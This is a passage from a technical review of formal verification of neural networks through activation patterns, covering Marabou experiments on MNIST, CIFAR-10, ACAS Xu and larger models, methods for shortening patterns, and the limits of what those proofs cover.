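The experiment with the 9 used seven MNIST images from the 2021 verification competition, all with known counterexamples. Six belong to the network with four layers of 256 units and one to a network with six such layers. With zero tolerance and pixel changes of up to 0.05, Marabou proved 33 of the 63 queries, found 10 counterexamples and timed out on 20. With 1% tolerance, it proved all 63 for pixel changes of up to 0.05 and 57 for changes of up to 0.3.

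For CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs and seven images that also had known counterexamples. Each query concerned only one wrong class and had a 30-minute limit. The table shows for how many of the seven images Marabou completed a proof.

| Largest pixel change | 1% tolerance | 5% tolerance | 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
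| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

With 5% tolerance, two images timed out at 0.024 but were proved at 0.12. A proof for the larger box also covers the smaller one, so the number of images proved at 0.024 is really four.

These proofs may cover few real images. Geng and colleagues do not report how many CIFAR-10 test images follow the patterns, and only 8% of MNIST test images did at a tolerance of 10%. A combined query can also be UNSAT because no input in the box follows the pattern. Reference images that follow their own class's pattern would rule this out, but Geng and colleagues do not report whether they do.

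### Releasing units that the proof does not need

The pattern in the three-unit example fixes more phases than the proof needs. If we require only that the third unit is active, x1 is still at least 0.5. Each ReLU outputs at least its pre-activation, so the score is at least 3·x1 − 0.5, and therefore at least 1. The shorter pattern covers nine of the ten training inputs instead of eight. If we drop the requirement on the third unit as well, the pattern also includes the input (0.2, 0.1), where the network makes an error, so the proof fails.

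A pattern is minimal if it passes verification but releasing any of its fixed units makes it fail. There can be several minimal patterns of different sizes. The 2024 paper by Geng and colleagues gives three ways to shorten a pattern:

- **Coarsen** releases one unit at a time and fixes it again if the proof fails. One pass is enough, because releasing more units later only enlarges the input set and cannot repair a failed proof.
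- **StochCoarsen** releases a random group of units at once. If the proof succeeds, it continues from the shorter pattern and releases a larger share the next time. If the proof fails, it tries another group and releases a smaller share.
- **OptAdvPrune** first generates misclassified inputs with standard attacks. It keeps every fixed unit whose phase differs on at least one of these inputs, releases the others and calls the verifier only at the end.

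In the example, (0.2, 0.1) differs from the full pattern only in the third unit, so OptAdvPrune would immediately find the minimal pattern.

The table shows results for the digits 0, 1 and 4 on the network with four layers of 256 units. The starting patterns have a tolerance of 1%.

| Method | Fixed units (0 / 1 / 4) | Verifier calls (0 / 1 / 4) | Test images covered (0 / 1 / 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
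| Starting pattern | 751 / 745 / 712 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 71.5% / 70.1% / 75.2% |
| Coarsen | 480 / 491 / 506 | 751 / 745 / 712 | 98.8% / 98.6% / 97.5% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 / 559 / 562 | 33 / 27 / 25 | 93.0% / 93.7% / 93.6% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 / 630 / 699 | 15 / 18 / 21 | 81.3% / 85.5% / 84.1% |

Fixing fewer units covers more images but makes the query harder, because Marabou may have to split each released unit. Geng and colleagues allowed five minutes per call and kept a unit fixed if the call timed out. Some of the units left fixed may therefore be unnecessary for the property, and a faster verifier might release them.

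On a small breast tumour classifier with four layers of 32 units, Coarsen released a larger share of the fixed units. For one of the two classes, it reduced the number of fixed units from 102 to 31 and raised the share of test cases covered from 81% to 95%. On a two-dimensional slice of the ACAS Xu inputs, boxes around three reference points covered 4% of the region where the advisory is "weak left". A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26%, and releasing units raised this to 32%.

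Geng and colleagues also estimate that the shorter MNIST patterns describe regions up to a billion times larger. But an image has 784 pixels, so widening every pixel's range by just 2.7% would increase a region's volume by the same factor.

The MNIST figures need an independent check. For the digit 1, the starting pattern covers 70% of the test images, whereas the 2023 paper reports 84% for the same tolerance. The appendix also gives identical Coarsen results for the digits 0, 2 and 7, which looks like a copying error. The paper accepts a pattern if it passes verification either alone or with a distance bound, but does not specify which the experiments used. If they used the distance bound, the proofs would cover only images near a reference image, not 98% of the test set.

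### Does the pattern leave out the network's mistakes?

A pattern learned from the network's own behaviour can exclude inputs that the network gets wrong. In the experiment on the digit 1, Marabou found counterexamples for three wrong digits within 0.2 of the image when no pattern was used. With the 1% pattern, it found none in the same network. The counterexamples still exist, but they don't follow the pattern, so they are no longer in the input set. The network is therefore still not robust around that image, despite the proof.

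Geng and colleagues exclude such inputs on purpose. Nobody can write down which images show a 1, so they treat the pattern as a possible machine-checkable definition of the digit and compare it with human labels. This comparison is partly independent of the network. At 1% tolerance, 7,839 test images follow a pattern, and 99.7% of them have the matching label. (No image counts twice, because Geng and colleagues proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at this tolerance.)

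They also show images that follow the pattern of a digit other than their label, such as a "7" that looks like a 1, and argue that the labels are wrong. However, the examples in their appendix come from the patterns with zero tolerance, and the zero-tolerance pattern for the digit 1 failed verification.

This reply addresses images that a pattern wrongly includes, but the objection concerns images that it leaves out. At 1% tolerance, 2,161 test images follow no pattern, and the proofs do not cover them. Geng and colleagues do not report how many of these images the network misclassifies.

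Checking whether a new image matches a proved pattern requires running the network, which already gives the predicted class. The proof adds only that every other input with the same pattern gets the same class. Whether that class is correct still depends on the comparison with human labels.

The objection does not apply if engineers choose the input set independently of the pattern and use the pattern only as a step in the proof. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues did this for ACAS Xu in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They first proved that every input with a certain pattern in the fifth layer gets the advisory "clear of conflict", and then that every input in a given range of distances, angles and speeds has this pattern. If any input in that range got a different advisory, one of the two proofs would fail.

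The two proofs took 5 and 2 minutes, compared with 31 minutes for a direct proof with Reluplex. These times exclude learning the pattern, which took about 45 seconds per layer. The first proof succeeded only after Gopinath and colleagues fixed 48 of the layer's 50 units. For two other properties, no single pattern covered all the known inputs in the required range. The best pattern covered 5,276 of 7,618 inputs for one property and 256 of 441 for the other, so Gopinath and colleagues had to divide the proofs into further cases.

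### How far the method has scaled

Later work has not extended the proofs to much larger networks. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that learns rules from one layer at a time and passes them to Marabou. The paper tests the tool on a small digit classifier with two convolutional layers, followed by layers of 32 and 10 units.

Marabou proved one rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. That rule limits the values in the ten-unit layer, which are apparently the output scores, so little of the network remained to be verified. For a rule for the digit 2, which fixes phases in the 32-unit layer, Marabou excluded six of the nine wrong digits and timed out on the other three, taking 20 minutes in total. Both queries also limited each pixel to its range in the training images that follow the rule, so the proofs do not cover images that follow the rule but have pixels outside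 those ranges.

Pattern queries were still hard for Marabou in 2026, when it solved at most a fifth of them in the experiments on lookahead branching.

For larger models, researchers have tested patterns only on data. Geng and colleagues (2024) applied OptAdvPrune to the 8,192 units in the fully connected layers of VGG-19, an image classifier too large for them to verify. For five classes, the patterns covered 23% to 41% of the test images. None of the misclassified images that two standard attacks produced matched the patterns, but those attacks tried only to change the class. An attacker who knew the pattern could also try to preserve its phases.

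Gopinath and colleagues tried their tool on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using 497 pictures of cars and trucks. They looked for a rule that predicts when CLIP classifies a picture correctly. Among the pictures it covered, the best-supported rule was right on every training picture but only 67% of the test pictures.
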